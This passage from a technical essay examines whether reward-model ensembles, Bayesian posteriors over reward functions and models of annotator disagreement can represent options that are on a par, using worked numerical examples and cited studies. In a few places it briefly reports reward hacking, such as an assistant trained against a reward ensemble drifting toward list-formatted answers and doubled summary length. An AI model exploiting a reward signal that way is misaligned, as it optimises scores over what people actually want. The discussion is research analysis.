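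A developer could set the members' weights by hand or try to learn them from choices. With learned weights, disagreement would be evidence of parity only if members reliably disagreed about options that are on a par and agreed about options that are not, and ordinary training guarantees neither.

### Disagreement shrinks as data grow

Suppose people's weights vary evenly from 0.4 to 0.6, and the data are symmetric, so that every comparison also appears with the two dimensions swapped. The best fit for a reward model that learns a single w is then w = 0.5. With unlimited data, every ensemble member converges on that weight, whatever its seed, and ranks A+ above B. But B ranks higher at about 35 per cent of the permissible weights, so the two are still on a par.

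The members may keep disagreeing about A and B because the two tie at w = 0.5, so a tiny error in w is enough to put either one ahead. A small improvement to A ends the disagreement, as it would if A and B were equally good.

The table shows how quickly the disagreement about A+ and B could disappear. We assume that each member learns w from its own sample, with normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 0.05 after 100 comparisons and is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

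| Comparisons per member | Standard deviation of w | Members that rank B above A+ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | almost none |

With 100 comparisons, the share of members that favour B is close to the share of permissible weights that favour B. This is a coincidence, since the members would split the same way if 0.5 were the only permissible weight. Only the amount of data changes from row to row.

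Ensembles whose members differ only in their random seeds don't even measure this sampling error. Coste and colleagues trained all five members on the same data, so an unlucky sample that led to an estimate of w = 0.46 would bias all of them in the same way. At that weight B ranks above A+, and the members could also agree on this.

Learning an unconstrained score for each option, instead of a weight, would not preserve the parity either. With unlimited data of the kind that distorted the Bradley-Terry scores in the previous section, all members would converge on the same distorted scores and rank B above A.

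*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves a similar result about ignorance. In Young's example, a hidden coin flip determines whether a label has a 10 or a 90 per cent chance of being 1, and nothing in the available data depends on the flip. An ensemble could represent this ignorance if half its members predicted 10 per cent and half predicted 90 per cent. But the best single prediction is 50 per cent, so successful training moves every member there. When Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem, disagreement among the members fell from 0.231 to 0.00035, while the true uncertainty stayed at 0.368.

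Parity disappears from the running example similarly. Ensemble members at w = 0.4 and w = 0.6 would preserve information about the range, but w = 0.5 fits the pooled choices better than either. Young's theorem assumes that there is one best predictor and that training finds it. Large reward models may not meet these conditions, so some disagreement can remain in practice.

### Disagreement where there is one right ranking

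Disagreement that remains may reflect the models' random starting values rather than parity. Young also studies linear models whose data leave some parameters undetermined. Suppose such a model has one weight for each dimension, and its only training example is a numerical rating of an option at (1, 0). Training fixes the weight on the first dimension but leaves the second at its random starting value. If the starting values have standard deviation α, the predicted gap between A and B has standard deviation 4α. The developer can therefore make the ensemble disagree ten times as much, raising this standard deviation from 0.4 to 4, by increasing α from 0.1 to 1.

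Parity is impossible in the experiment by Coste and colleagues, because the large reward model gives every response one score, which makes exactly one ranking correct. The small reward models still disagreed about the responses, and their variance started much higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The variance also grew as the language model learned to earn high scores. It nearly tripled when the labels had no noise and the language model was trained to maximize the mean score. Here the variance reflected mistakes in the data and the reward models' difficulty with new kinds of responses.

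Eisenstein and colleagues found a similar result with human data. Their 25 reward models for each task had nearly equal accuracy on responses like those in the training data, with standard deviations of at most 1.2 percentage points. But on the summary and dialogue tasks, two reward models with different pretraining seeds gave their highest scores to different responses out of 16 more than half the time. Disagreement increased further after a language model was trained against one of them. The comparisons had not determined how to score the new responses, so the reward models extrapolated differently.

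The ten reward heads in Banerjee and colleagues' ensemble also disagreed, although they learned from the same roughly 50,000 comparisons. The variance of their scores for a single response ranged from about 3 to 14. The score gap between the preferred and the rejected response also varied across heads, so the heads differed by more than a constant. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the disagreement to limited data and randomness in training. Much of it may come from the heads' starting values, because the heads trained together for only half a pass through the data. With the language model frozen, fitting a head is ordinary logistic regression, so longer training should bring the heads' predictions closer together.

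The choice of random seed seems to matter most when options are nearly equal. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trained reward models with five seeds and tested them on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Their overall results varied by about 0.011, but their results on the ties section, where several answers are about equally good, varied by 0.072. Repeating the training with one fixed seed reduced this to 0.008. These figures describe benchmark results rather than disagreement about individual answers, but they suggest that chance can easily change the ranking of nearly equal options.

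Wang rejects another possible sign of a hard choice, that an AI system gives its options roughly even probabilities, because equality and uncertainty can also produce this pattern. The same objection applies to disagreement between seeds. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) already treats disagreement among its networks as a sign of limited data, and separately measures disagreement among annotators as a sign that the objective is ambiguous.

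### Agreement where all members are wrong

The members of an ensemble can also agree when they are all wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat assistant against an ensemble of five reward models, each pretrained from a different seed, and about half of the assistant's answers became lists. In the preference data, lists made up about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers. Three of the five reward models also produced this result when used alone. Training against another ensemble doubled the length of summaries. Their paper, *Helping or Herding?*, suggests that the reward models had all extrapolated in the same wrong direction, so there was no disagreement for a combining rule to penalise.

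Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the two kinds of error. In the simplest version of their model, each member's score is the true quality of a response plus an error c that all members share and an independent error uⱼ of its own. For J members,

$$\text{variance of the mean error} = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

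The shared error does not appear in the formula for disagreement. With five members, and a variance of 1 for both the shared and individual errors, the expected disagreement is 0.8 and the variance of the mean error is 1.2. Raising the variance of the shared error to 10 raises the variance of the mean error to 10.2 but leaves the expected disagreement at 0.8. Adding members would not help, because it reduces only the part of the mean error that comes from individual errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) likewise shows that training against a biased ensemble average produces a language model that fits that average.

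Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the members' scores can detect the shared error without outside information or further assumptions. Adding some amount to a response's true quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Parity poses a similar problem, because when every member has converged on w = 0.5, their scores are the same whether that is the only permissible weight or the middle of a wide range. The formulas also assume that each response has one true quality, so they would count any difference between permissible weightings as error.

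Ensemble members that start from the same pretrained model are especially likely to share errors. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preferences, starting from different language models. For a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, the reward model based on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one based on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest. The researchers also trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, and found that the difference was largest at the start and narrowed during training. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and reward models based on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from the others after that many.

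An ensemble built only on Gemma would hide this difference. An ensemble built on both would show a conflict between love and freedom that looks very much like two permissible ways to weigh them. The conflict comes from the pretrained models, not from the people whose choices supplied the data, so it isn't evidence that both weightings are permissible, though they may be.

### Choosing the range by hand

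Wang's ensemble avoids these training problems if the designer sets the weights directly. More data will not pull the members together, and their disagreements have a known source. But the verdicts then depend on the range that the designer chose:

| Weights of the two members | A and B | A+ and B | (11, 4) and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 and 0.52 | hard choice | A+ preferred | (11, 4) preferred |
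| 0.4 and 0.6 | hard choice | hard choice | (11, 4) preferred |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | hard choice | hard choice | hard choice |

Each of these ensembles passes the small-improvement test if the improvement to A is small enough. Passing therefore shows that an ensemble can represent parity, but it isn't evidence that the designer chose the right range of weights. If the designer allowed every weight from 0 to 1, no improvement to A on the first dimension alone could make it better than B. Wang criticises methods that stop at this point because they can't distinguish a hard choice from an easy one, such as the choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake.

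Current engineering practice does not supply the right range either. In Wang's example of self-driving cars, engineers use test scenarios to set the weights on safety, comfort and progress, and researchers look for ranges that keep the car reliable in different driving conditions. A range chosen for reliability may leave out some permissible trade-offs between safety and comfort, and may include some that are impermissible.

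To learn the range instead, an ensemble would need something that keeps its members different as the data grow. The usual loss doesn't do this, because it rewards each member only for predicting the choices. A developer could add a reward for disagreement, but the range would then depend partly on how strong the developer made that reward. Training each member on a different person's choices might also keep the members different. Their weights would then come from data, but they would be the weights those people happen to use, which may not cover everything those people could permissibly prefer.

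## What a Bayesian posterior over reward functions measures

A developer can give every candidate reward function a probability and revise the probabilities as answers come in, instead of training several reward models. The revised probabilities form the posterior, which developers often approximate with an ensemble because that takes less computation. A posterior can include reward functions that rank A and B differently, so, like an ensemble, it resembles a set of permissible orderings.

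### Bayes' rule for a reward function

Write R for a reward function and D for the comparisons collected so far. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

$$P(R \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(D)}$$

The prior, P(R), is the probability the developer gives R before seeing any answers. The likelihood, P(D | R), is the probability of the observed answers if people choose according to R. Dividing by P(D) makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

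Suppose a developer considers only three values for the weight w and gives each a prior probability of one third. The likelihood comes from the Bradley-Terry model with the earlier slope of 2.42.

| Weight | Chance of choosing A over B | Prior | After one choice of A | After 10 choices of A and 10 of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12.6% | 33.3% | 8.4% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 99.94% |
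| 0.6 | 87.4% | 33.3% | 58.3% | 0.03% |

Twenty evenly split answers make the developer almost certain that w is 0.5, and therefore that A+ is better than B, because it is better at that weight. But if all three weights are permissible, A+ and B are on a par, and the prior was closer to the set of permissible orderings than the posterior is.

This happens because the likelihood assumes that a single reward function produces all the answers. Each choice of A is then evidence against a weight of 0.4, and each choice of B is evidence against 0.6. On the permissible-orderings account, a person may make either choice, and neither shows that any of the weights is impermissible.

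### Learning a utility from 8 preferences and then 30

Most models consider far more than three candidates. Benavoli and colleagues give an example with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over curves. The options are numbers from 1 to 9, each standing for something a customer-service worker might do, and the height of a hidden curve at each number is the worker's utility for that option. A robot sees only preferences between pairs of options, and the first eight include 6.5 over 3.5, 7 over 5, and 3.5 over 8.5.

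The worker makes no slips in this example, so the likelihood of a curve is 1 if it fits all eight preferences and 0 otherwise. Updating removes every curve that violates a preference and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. All the remaining curves put 6.5 above 3.5 and 3.5 above 8.5, so they also put 6.5 above 8.5, a pair the robot never saw. They can still order other pairs differently, such as 1 and 7.5.

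After 30 preferences, the average of the remaining curves gives the same preferences as the hidden curve but has different heights. More preferences would not recover the heights, because stretching a curve without changing the order of its points leaves every preference the same. If the worker can make slips, the robot replaces the zeros and ones with a probability that rises with the difference in utility.

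Each curve ranks all the options, and Benavoli and colleagues assume here that no two options have exactly the same utility. The posterior may therefore give "A is better" and "B is better" 50 per cent each, but it gives "neither is better" no probability at all. (They also compute posteriors over two utilities at once, which do allow for incomparable options.)

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

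Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from what someone does over a series of steps, without asking them to compare anything. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave it a Bayesian form. They assume that an expert is trying to earn as much reward as possible but sometimes makes mistakes. The probability that the expert takes action a in state s is proportional to

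$$e^{\alpha Q^*(s, a, R)}$$

where Q* is the total future reward, under R, of taking that action and then acting as well as possible. A larger α means more confidence in the expert.

In their first example, the expert's usual action in one state leads back to that state 40 per cent of the time, and to each of two others 30 per cent of the time. The expert may value the first state or may be trying to reach either of the others, so at least three kinds of reward function fit this behaviour, each ranking a different state highest. The model assumes that the expert has just one reward function, drawn from a known prior. The posterior therefore describes an observer's uncertainty about which one it is, rather than a set of permissible orderings.

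Ramachandran and Amir also checked a posterior in a problem with 16 states. They compared rewards sampled from it with the rewards that would have led the expert to take the same steps, and the two distributions were very close. This is good evidence that the method finds the rewards compatible with the expert's behaviour, but it doesn't show that those rewards are permissible.

They prove that to lose as little reward as possible on average, a learner should act on the mean of the posterior. If the posterior is uniform over w from 0.4 to 0.6, the learner should act as if w were 0.5 and choose A+ over B. This rule makes sense for a learner who doesn't know the right weight, but it counts a permissible choice as a loss, as does the robot that overrules a person's choice of B.

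Other methods use the spread differently. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) guards against the worst case among the compatible rewards instead of averaging over them. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a rule that raises an option's score when its reward is more uncertain. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes using a posterior to find behaviour that works well despite the uncertainty and to decide what data to collect next. All three aim at one unknown reward or replace the spread with a single score.

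### Bayesian reward models for language models

A language model has too many parameters for an exact posterior, so developers usually approximate one for a small part of the network. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, use only the final layer, which has about 512 parameters. They train the reward model in the usual way, then measure how steeply the loss rises as those parameters move away from their best values. A steep rise means the data fit only a narrow range of values, so the posterior is narrow.

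Their method uses this posterior to choose which comparisons to request. In one mode, it pairs the response that currently looks best with the rival whose predicted chance of winning is most uncertain. That uncertainty can become very small while the predicted chance stays at 50 per cent. The method then moves on to other pairs, even if the two responses are on a par.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares several such methods, including ensembles and a Bayesian final layer. In the Bayesian version, a list of numbers z represents each response, and the spread of its score is

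$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum (z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top$$

The sum runs over all the comparisons, with z⁺ for the winner and z⁻ for the loser, and λ sets the width of the prior. The full formula also gives each comparison a weight that depends on the predicted rewards, but the researchers leave this weight out to save computation. Swapping the winner and the loser changes the sign of z⁺ − z⁻, but the product in the sum stays the same. The spread therefore depends on which responses people compared, not on how they answered. A thousand answers about a pair give the same spread whether they are unanimous or evenly split.

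*RewardUQ* also uses a strict definition of confidence, under which the model counts as confident about a pair only if the two responses' score ranges do not overlap. This definition has the same fault as Gert's separate ranges, because it can count the model as unsure about A+ and A even though A+ scores higher at every positive weight.

In *RewardUQ*, the Bayesian final layer scored highest in most settings, though no method was best in all of them. The methods' predicted chances of winning were fairly accurate on average, with calibration errors below 0.1. But, as with a single reward model, an accurate prediction of 50 per cent does not show that two options are on a par.

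### Spread that more data do not remove

The uncertainty about w in these examples comes from having too few answers, and it shrinks as people give more. Some uncertainty does not shrink. If two reward functions give every possible answer the same probability, their likelihoods cancel and

$$\frac{P(R_1 \mid D)}{P(R_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)}$$

If two reward functions assign the same probability to every possible answer, the ratio of their posterior probabilities stays equal to the ratio in the developer's prior, however many answers are collected. For example, adding a constant to every Bradley-Terry score gives a new reward function that predicts the same choices as the original. These arbitrary constants could inflate the measured spread of an ensemble, so *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that keeps its ensembles' scores close to zero.

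Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which reward functions different kinds of unlimited data would leave indistinguishable. One way to produce such functions is potential shaping. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

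$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a person can walk from the hall to the kitchen either directly or through the garden. The garden has a potential of 10, and the hall and kitchen each have a potential of 0.

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hall to kitchen | 10 | 10 |
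| Hall to garden | 0 | 9 |
| Garden to kitchen | 20 | 10 |
| Discounted total through the garden | 18 | 18 |

Entering the garden is worth nothing in itself under the original reward and 9 under the shaped reward. But each route's total is the same under both reward functions, so nobody can tell them apart by watching which way the person walks.

Comparing complete routes from the hall doesn't help either, because people would compare the same totals. Comparing parts of routes does help, because entering the garden is as good as doing nothing under the original reward but better under the shaped one. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of all possible parts of routes would determine the reward of every possible step if people's errors followed the Bradley-Terry curve exactly. If people made no errors, the comparisons would reveal less, because they would show the order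 of the totals but not how far apart they are.

Later work shows that the problem is general. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that expert behaviour identifies rewards for actions only up to shaping, however rich the data. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) adds a constraint that picks one reward function from each group of indistinguishable ones, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general spaces of states and actions. *UBP2* (2026) makes the same point about comparisons, and accepts any reward that produces the same preferences in place of the true one.

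Both reward functions in the garden example rank the garden route above the direct one, so they do not put the routes on a par.

Data can also leave real disagreements about rankings unresolved. Suppose a model has a separate weight for each dimension, with a prior centred on zero, and people compare only A = (8, 4) and B = (4, 8). An even split shows that the two weights are equal, but not whether they are positive. After a million such answers, the posterior still gives A+ only a 50 per cent chance of being better than A. This reflects ignorance rather than parity, because no permissible weighting ranks A above A+. A few comparisons between A+ and A would remove most of that ignorance.

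Something similar can happen when a developer learns a reward in one environment and uses it in another. Skalse and colleagues show that the data may barely constrain the rewards that matter in the new environment, so candidate rewards could rank the options there in opposite ways. But their analysis assumes one true reward, so the disagreement shows only that the data have not identified it.

### Comparing whole models

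Bayes' rule can also compare one model of choice with another. Suppose a person chooses A+ over A in all 20 trials. Under the Bradley-Terry model with independent noise, they choose A+ in each trial with probability 0.647, so the probability of 20 such choices is 0.647²⁰, or about 0.00017. If the person's weight instead varies from 0.4 to 0.6, they always choose A+ and the probability is 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 6,000 to 1 in favour of varying weights. A developer who initially thought independent noise was 100 times as likely as varying weights would now think varying weights about 60 times as likely.

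This does not depend much on the slope of 2.42. Suppose A also beats B in 10 of 20 trials and A+ beats B in 13 of 20. Even if the developer picks the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores after seeing all 60 answers, the answers are about 100 times less probable under those scores than under varying weights.

The evidence for varying weights is much weaker when the alternative is a model in which similar options share noise. The nested logit model with λ = 0.1 assigns a probability of about 0.95 to 20 wins in 20, so the data favour varying weights over it by only about 1.05 to 1.

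The same data do not favour parity over a person whose weight fluctuates. Under the fluctuation hypothesis, 0.5 is the only correct weight, but the person's actual weight varies evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. Under the parity hypothesis, every weight in that range is permissible, and the person adopts one at random for each choice. Both hypotheses assign a probability of 1 to 20 wins in 20, and they assign the same probability as each other to any other set of forced comparisons. A developer who gave parity a 20 per cent chance against fluctuation before the experiment should therefore still give it 20 per cent afterwards.

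### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers usually divide uncertainty into two parts. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right, and aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data that would remain even if one knew the right model. *RewardUQ* gives a standard formula for the division. Let Y be 1 if a person chooses A over B and 0 otherwise, and let θ stand for the unknown parameters:

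$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(E[Y \mid \theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{E_\theta\big(\mathrm{Var}[Y \mid \theta]\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

When A has a 50 per cent chance overall, the total is always 0.25. How it divides depends on the model:

| Assumption | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|
| w is known to be 0.5, and choices are noisy | 0 | 0.25 |
| w is either 0.4 or 0.6, and choices are noisy | 0.14 | 0.11 |
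| w is either 0.4 or 0.6, and choices have no noise | 0.25 | 0 |

Parity doesn't belong in the epistemic part of the uncertainty, because that part measures ignorance about which weight is right. Someone who knew every fact about A and B, including which weights are permissible, would have no such ignorance, but A and B would still be on a par.

It doesn't fit the aleatoric part either, because parity is compatible with perfectly consistent choices, and the rectangles produced random choices without parity.

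Many reward models have only two categories of uncertainty, aleatoric (randomness) and epistemic (ignorance). *RewardUQ* assumes a fixed reward, so any randomness comes from the answers. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build each response's reward from a set of random factors. They count ambiguity in people's preferences as aleatoric and uncertainty about the factors' weights as epistemic. If people split because two responses are on a par, this model can only represent the split as randomness, ignorance or a mix of the two.

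Another approach gives each response an average score and a variance. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that comparisons alone can't determine both, because doubling all the averages and standard deviations leaves every predicted choice the same. They fix the scale by adding two labels to some responses, one for whether the response's quality exceeds a lower threshold and one for whether it exceeds a higher threshold. If a response exceeds 5 in 84 per cent of judgements and 7 in 16 per cent, its average must be about 6 and its standard deviation about 1.

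Those labels make the variance identifiable, but the variance still doesn't represent parity. The model treats each response's noise as independent. A and B are each chosen half the time, so they have the same average. For A+ to beat A and B+ to beat B almost every time, all four must have small variances. But then A+ would also beat B almost every time if the two improvements are the same size, so the model can't reproduce the small-improvement pattern. Fang and colleagues also got their threshold labels from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so the recovered variances partly depend on those models.

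### Sets in which no member is the right one

An older alternative keeps a set of functions without asking which one is right. The philosopher Isaac Levi applied it to probability. He held that rational people often should treat more than one probability function as permissible, so their state of belief is a set of functions. In *Imprecise and indeterminate probabilities* (2000), he calls such judgements indeterminate. He calls a judgement imprecise if the person has an exact probability but can't observe or state it. A posterior over one reward fits the imprecise case, while a set of permissible orderings is closer to the indeterminate one.

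Levi treated values in the same way, with a set of permissible utility functions. In *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995) gave axioms for preferences that may leave some options unranked, and proved that a set of expected utilities can represent any preferences that satisfy these axioms. Two further axioms allow a representation by pairs of one probability function and one utility function.

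By Levi's choice rule, an option is admissible if it has the highest expected utility under at least one permissible pair. The functions in the set have no probabilities assigned to them, and the rule does not average over them. If w can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, both options are admissible in a choice between A and B, and also in a choice between A+ and B. In a choice between A and A+, only A+ is admissible.

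Under this rule, pairwise comparisons don't always show which of three options are admissible. The compromise C = (5.9, 5.9) is on a par with A and with B, so it is admissible against either one alone. When all three are available, C is not admissible, because at every weight either A or B is worth at least 6. The cautious ensemble that ranks options by their lowest score would rank C first.

Choices from larger menus can also distinguish sets of weights that pairwise comparisons can't. Let D = (6.1, 6.1), and compare the set {0.4, 0.6} with the interval [0.4, 0.6]. Both put D on a par with A and with B. When A, B and D are all available, D is admissible only under the interval, because it ranks first at w = 0.5 but not at 0.4 or 0.6. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, show that admissible choices of this kind can distinguish any two different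 sets of probabilities. The weights here behave mathematically like probabilities.

Levi's sets can differ from Rabinowicz's because Levi's describe what a person is committed to, and a person may be undecided between two options even when one really is better.

A developer could combine the two approaches by putting a prior on whole sets, such as ranges of permissible weights, and updating it from forced comparisons. The likelihood would need a rule for how people pick a weight from their range. If they pick uniformly from a range centred on 0.5, a 64.7 per cent win rate for A+ over B implies a range from 0.4 to 0.6. If they favour the middle of such a range, with the probability falling linearly to zero at each end, the same win rate implies a range from about 0.32 to 0.68. The developer could use comparisons with larger improvements to A to find out which distribution of weights people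 use, but not which weights are permissible.

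## Disagreement among annotators and the range of permissible preferences

Developers usually collect comparisons from many annotators, who often disagree. If the annotators have settled but different orderings of the options, more data won't reduce these to a single ordering. To treat the annotators' orderings as the set of permissible ones, a developer would have to infer them from the annotators' answers and assume that the orderings people hold are the ones they are permitted to hold, which may be false.

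### A distribution of scores for each response

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's answer but does not reach the reward model. In the paper's example, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and its developer asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility each from the distraction, while the other 20 per cent gain 10 units each. Including the information adds an average of 1.2 units per user, but 80 per cent of users prefer to leave it out, so the chatbot learns to omit it.

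Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when annotators compare every pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their Borda count, an option's average chance of beating the others. This explains why the model ranked B = (4, 8) above A = (8, 4) when the weight w varied from 0.4 to 0.6, although the two tied in direct comparisons. With A+ = (8.5, 4) included, A wins 25 per cent of its comparisons, B 43 per cent and A+ 82 per cent.

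Their alternative, distributional preference learning, gives each response a distribution of scores. In one version the distribution is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2 + \sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

Another version assigns a probability to each score in a fixed list. In both versions, the spread represents variation in the answers rather than a shortage of data, so it can stay wide even if the developer collects many more comparisons.

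The researchers tested the method on a dataset in which raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They measured r², the share of the variation in scores that the responses explain. With normal distributions, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined. The lower combined value revealed the conflict between the two instructions, even though the model had no information about which one applied to each pair.

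They then gave each response a cautious score, the first percentile of its distribution. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, the harmful response ranked higher 25 per cent of the time under an ordinary reward model and 13 per cent of the time under the cautious score from the version with a list of scores.

Hidden context includes a person's random errors as well as differences between people, so a learner can't tell from a wide distribution alone what caused it. Separate distributions also lose the same information as Gert's separate ranges. Suppose a learner correctly infers that A's value is spread evenly from 5.6 to 6.4 and A+'s from 5.8 to 6.7. If it draws the two values independently, it predicts that A+ beats A only 75 per cent of the time. In fact, A+ always beats A, because the same weight determines both values.

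Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) partly address this in *Diverging Preferences* by letting the scores of two responses be correlated during training, based on the share of annotators who call the pair a tie. This would not help with A+ and A, since nobody who sees that A+ is better would call them tied.

### Mixtures of annotator types

A mixture model assumes that annotators come in a few types, each with its own pattern of choice, and estimates how common each type is. Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Behavioral Types*, work out when anonymous choices reveal those shares. They write the observed choice frequencies as

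$$p = M\pi$$

where M contains each type's chance of choosing each option and π contains the shares of the types. The analyst needs to know only which options each type might choose. For choices from a single menu, the frequencies determine the shares, apart from rare coincidences, exactly when the analyst can pair every type with a different option that it sometimes chooses. The menu therefore needs at least as many options as there are types.

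Suppose each annotator has a weight of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6. In a choice between A and D = (6.1, 6.1), those at 0.4 and 0.5 both choose D, so the choice frequencies give only their combined share. If B is also available, those at 0.4 choose B, those at 0.5 choose D and those at 0.6 choose A, so the choice frequencies equal the share of annotators with each weight.

The same condition explains why a forced comparison can hide undecided annotators. There are three types of annotator (those who favour A, those who favour B and those who might pick either) but only two options.

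Asking the same person again helps separate lasting differences between people from changes within one person. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* measures lasting disagreement as the rate at which two annotators disagree minus the rate at which one annotator, asked twice, gives different answers. Suppose annotators split evenly over a pair of options, so that two of them disagree half the time. If one annotator asked twice changes their answer 25 per cent of the time, the difference is 25 percentage points. It would be 50 points if everyone had a fixed preference, and zero if everyone answered at random.

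### Why one comparison per annotator is too little

In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) study what a developer can learn about a population by asking each person very few questions. They describe each response by a list of features and each person by a list of weights on those features. Datasets often omit annotators' identities, so in effect they contain one comparison per person.

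Consider two populations judging responses that differ in length and formality. In the first, half the people want long responses and half want short ones, and nobody cares about formality. In the second, half want formal responses and half want informal ones, and nobody cares about length. Any comparison between responses that differ in both features splits both populations evenly. One comparison per person isn't enough to distinguish the populations, even though a very long response would divide the first and leave the second indifferent.

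Two comparisons per person are enough here:

| Question | Wants long | Wants short | Wants formal | Wants informal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and formal, or short and informal? | long | short | formal | informal |
| Long and informal, or short and formal? | long | short | formal | informal |
| Picks the longer response | both times | never | once | once |

In the first population, each person picks the longer response both times or neither time. In the second, everyone picks it exactly once. The answers to each question split evenly in both populations, so the developer must record which two answers came from the same person to tell the populations apart.

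Ge and colleagues prove that, in general, one comparison per person identifies the population's average weights but not their spread, while two identify the whole distribution. A single graded question, which asks whether the person strongly prefers one response, also identifies the distribution. These results assume that the developer can construct pairs of responses with any mix of differences in their features.

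They also assume that everyone's list of weights has the same overall length, which removes differences in how strongly people feel. Without such an assumption, comparisons may not even show which response has the higher average value, as in the Pell Grant example. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that this problem can arise with just two responses to one prompt.

The running example is easier because everyone puts a positive weight on both dimensions, so no two people want exactly opposite things. If each person's weight is fixed, we can learn the distribution of weights from one answer per person by asking people to compare B with better and worse versions of A.

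### Models of individual annotators

A developer can also model each annotator separately instead of using types. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) does this for judgements of whether online comments are toxic. Its system learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment, much as a film site predicts what a user will like. The person deploying it chooses the make-up of a jury, for example six men and six women. The system repeatedly draws a jury with that make-up from the annotators, predicts its members' ratings and combines the results across juries.

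The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the juries implied by the original dataset. The moderators' juries changed the classification of 14 per cent of comments. The system's average error in predicting individual jurors' ratings was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts one rating for everyone.

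Modelling annotators separately can require many answers from each person, so some researchers group similar annotators instead. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) compares models of individuals with models of clusters of annotators who tend to agree.

The moderators' choice of jury resembles the designer's choice of weights in Wang's ensemble. A moderator may have good reason to give more seats to people who are often targets of online abuse, but this is a decision about whose views should count. It doesn't show that every juror's ordering is permissible, or that the jury includes every ordering that is.

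### What causes annotators to disagree

Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets of human judgements about chatbot responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference.

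The researchers developed a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 disputed pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then labelled another 50 pairs from each and agreed moderately well, with a kappa of nearly 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
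|---|---|---|
| The prompt allows different readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Whether the chatbot is able to do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
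| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

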